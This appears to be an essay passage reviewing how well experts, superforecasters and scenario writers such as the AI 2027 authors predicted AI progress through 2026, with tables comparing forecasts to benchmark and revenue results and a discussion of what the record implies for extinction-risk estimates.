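Early critics of AI were right to doubt that human-level machines were near, but some had poor reasons. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal mathematical systems, ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser objects that if human brains can be intelligent despite the theorem, it is hard to see why machines could not be.

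The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much better in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He examined how the programs of the time worked, and Muehlhauser judges that his criticisms were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with 1960s methods, and a reader who missed this would have kept believing him after the methods changed.

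Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also doubted the existing methods. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different sort of computer, one whose individual components had no simple, describable function. Today's neural networks are much like the computer he described. In 1963 he also warned that predictions about technology are usually too cautious, because people assume linear growth when technology tends to grow exponentially.

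Bold forecasts have continued to fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its twelve forecasts by August 2026. Only the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. One of the failed forecasts was that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The other three came from heads of AI companies, who expected that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human and join the workforce as agents. But the ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about careful ones.

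Counting hits and misses also treats a forecast that was one year too early the same as one that was forty years too early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that the company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous eighteen months. Anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

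### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to compare the forecasts of experts with those of superforecasters. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning.

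The organisers paid for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so on distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

The median superforecaster in the tournament expected "advanced AI" in 2060, and the median expert expected it in 2046. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game in 100 hours of play. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, and the five AI specialists who answered that question gave 9%. Not all good forecasters agreed with the superforecasters. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group that has done very well in forecasting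 contests, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%, although it used a somewhat different definition.

Very few of the superforecasters and experts changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading one another. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster finally put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%.

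Three years later, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
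| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts would have given about 65 times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. But the results all depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Each result alone favours the experts by a factor of about 2 to 4. This is some reason to prefer the experts on the speed of AI.

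These forecasters were too cautious about AI, but they expected much more progress on climate technology than took place. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters had forecast a median of $4.50, and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. So the AI results don't show that new technology always arrives sooner than sensible people think.

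Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters could not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Someone who assumes that little will change can therefore have an excellent average record and still be wrong about AI, much like Alexander's guard, who is right about nearly every noise outside the shop.

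### The surprises of 2025 and 2026

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. That August he joined a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, nearly his figure for 2030 more than three years early.

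His forecasts had been higher than most people's. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but it reached 53% a year earlier. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

Forecasts of progress in mathematics were the least accurate. Todd reports a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November, Alpöge released a computer-checked proof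 of another, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had made with Claude.

The researchers were badly wrong, but their median of 2054 still allowed some chance of an earlier solution. If the chance was the same every year and reached 50% after thirty years, it was about 2.3% a year, or 4.5% over the first two, which makes a solution that early surprising but not extraordinary. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected AI to have more trouble with problems that need new ideas than with hard problems that someone has already solved. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

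### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd identifies two mistakes in his own forecasts. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure about halfway between the old pace and the new one. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain trend, but the error grows quickly. On METR's older trend, time horizons double every seven months, which makes them 3.3 times as long after a year. On the newer trend, they double every four months and become 8 times as long. Someone who assumed a doubling every 5.5 months would have expected them to become 4.5 times as long, little more than half of what the faster trend produced.

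He also misread scores that grow by a steady percentage. When a score keeps doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it can look like a gain of only two points. If a score rose from 2% to 4% in three months, adding two points every quarter would give 12% a year later, while doubling every quarter would give 64%. Shannon had warned about this mistake in 1963.

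Scores can't exceed 100%, so odds are a better scale for measuring progress near the top of the range. A rise from 94% to 97% roughly doubles the odds that AI will solve a problem, just as a rise from 2% to 4% does. On this scale, progress on FrontierMath looks fairly steady. AI scored 2% in late 2024 and about 40% a year later. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, it would have scored about 90% by the end of September 2026. But such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in December 2024, and a forecaster who started from that figure would have expected only about 55% by the same date in 2026.

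Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. Other people were still too cautious the following spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey in which experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to be between three and four hours at the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

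### Forecasters who were not surprised

People who followed AI closely could sometimes predict it well. At the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI, forecast what would happen in 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were far more bullish than most people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

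| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
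| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests and slightly overestimated how well AI would repair software. Some underestimated scores on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish results that made their AI look dangerous. They also expected about half the revenue that the companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was.

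The half who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at these forecasts than the half who expected them later. Two people can predict the same test scores for next year but differ by decades on when AI will replace workers, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Predicting the scores accurately is therefore little evidence for either group's dates.

Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have had little effect on economic output and employment by now. Todd had written that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while", and *AI as Normal Technology* implies the same. Believers and sceptics agreed about this, so their being right hardly favours either side.

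### How close was AI 2027?

*AI 2027* is a good test of whether a forecast that seems wild can be roughly right, because it made many predictions that people could check. It placed superhuman AI in 2027, although Kokotajlo and colleagues later pointed out that this had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 by dividing the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace. They had expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%. They expected OpenAI to be worth $500 billion in June, and it reached that value in October. Its revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. Most of their less exact predictions held up. For example, they predicted that AI agents sold as personal assistants would struggle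 to find users while agents for programming caught on.

Their overall figure of 65% comes from averaging by category, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. The time horizon is harder to grade because their published curve contained a mistake. Measured horizons grew at 66% of the pace of that curve, but 104% of the pace of a typical run of the model behind it.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that overall progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, changes that take twelve months in the scenario would take 13 to 17 months. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet that anyone can check. Revenue, which does not depend on their judgment, has moved ahead of the scenario. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September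 2026, and Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

So far, events have run only months behind a scenario that many people found absurd in April 2025. But the early part of the scenario was the easiest to believe. In its last year, AI replaces human researchers and superintelligence arrives, and a good record on software tests and revenue is only modest evidence about whether those things will happen.

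Other forecasters have moved towards it. Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. These professional forecasters more than halved their estimate of the time left, which is notable. But their new forecast has yet to be tested, and it came the same month that METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland and his colleagues to move their date to 2027. If that assessment persuaded Sentinel too, the two revisions are largely one piece of evidence.

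### How far the record carries

Given this record, someone may want to raise the usual forecast of what AI will be able to do next year. In Todd's comparison, the typical panel member's forecasts were too low for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons, revenue and the share of work done with AI's help. After five underestimates out of five, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 6 in 7 chance that the next forecast will also be too low. But if one unexpected acceleration caused all five, they count as roughly one case, and the chance is 2 in 3. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so the bias may not last.

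The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters look. People write benchmarks for tasks that AI cannot yet do but might soon learn, and that are easy to score. AI has improved fastest on these tasks. Cautious forecasters might have looked much better on questions about home robots or drug approval times.

The record helps even less with the claim that AI could destroy humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute found no consistent relationship between how well people had done on the settled questions and how likely they thought the various catastrophes were. The long-range answers were also unstable. According to Hadshar, the experts' median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 16% for the period before 2070 but only 10% for the period up to 2100, which is inconsistent because the longer period includes the shorter one. In a survey of the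 public, estimates of the risk of extinction were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages.

AI has improved much faster than the superforecasters thought it would, which might be expected to make them much more worried. Some have changed their minds about AI's importance. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on the regular panel raised their estimate of its effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. By that spring, they expected AI to reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% reliability in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

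But the superforecasters in the tournament thought extinction from AI was very unlikely even though they thought AGI would probably arrive. They gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by then. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that they would have put the risk at only about 0.5% even if they had been certain of AGI. This is a rough estimate, because medians do not divide exactly and an earlier arrival leaves more years in which something could go wrong. Still, their low estimate rested mostly on what they thought would happen after AGI arrived, which scores on mathematics tests cannot settle.
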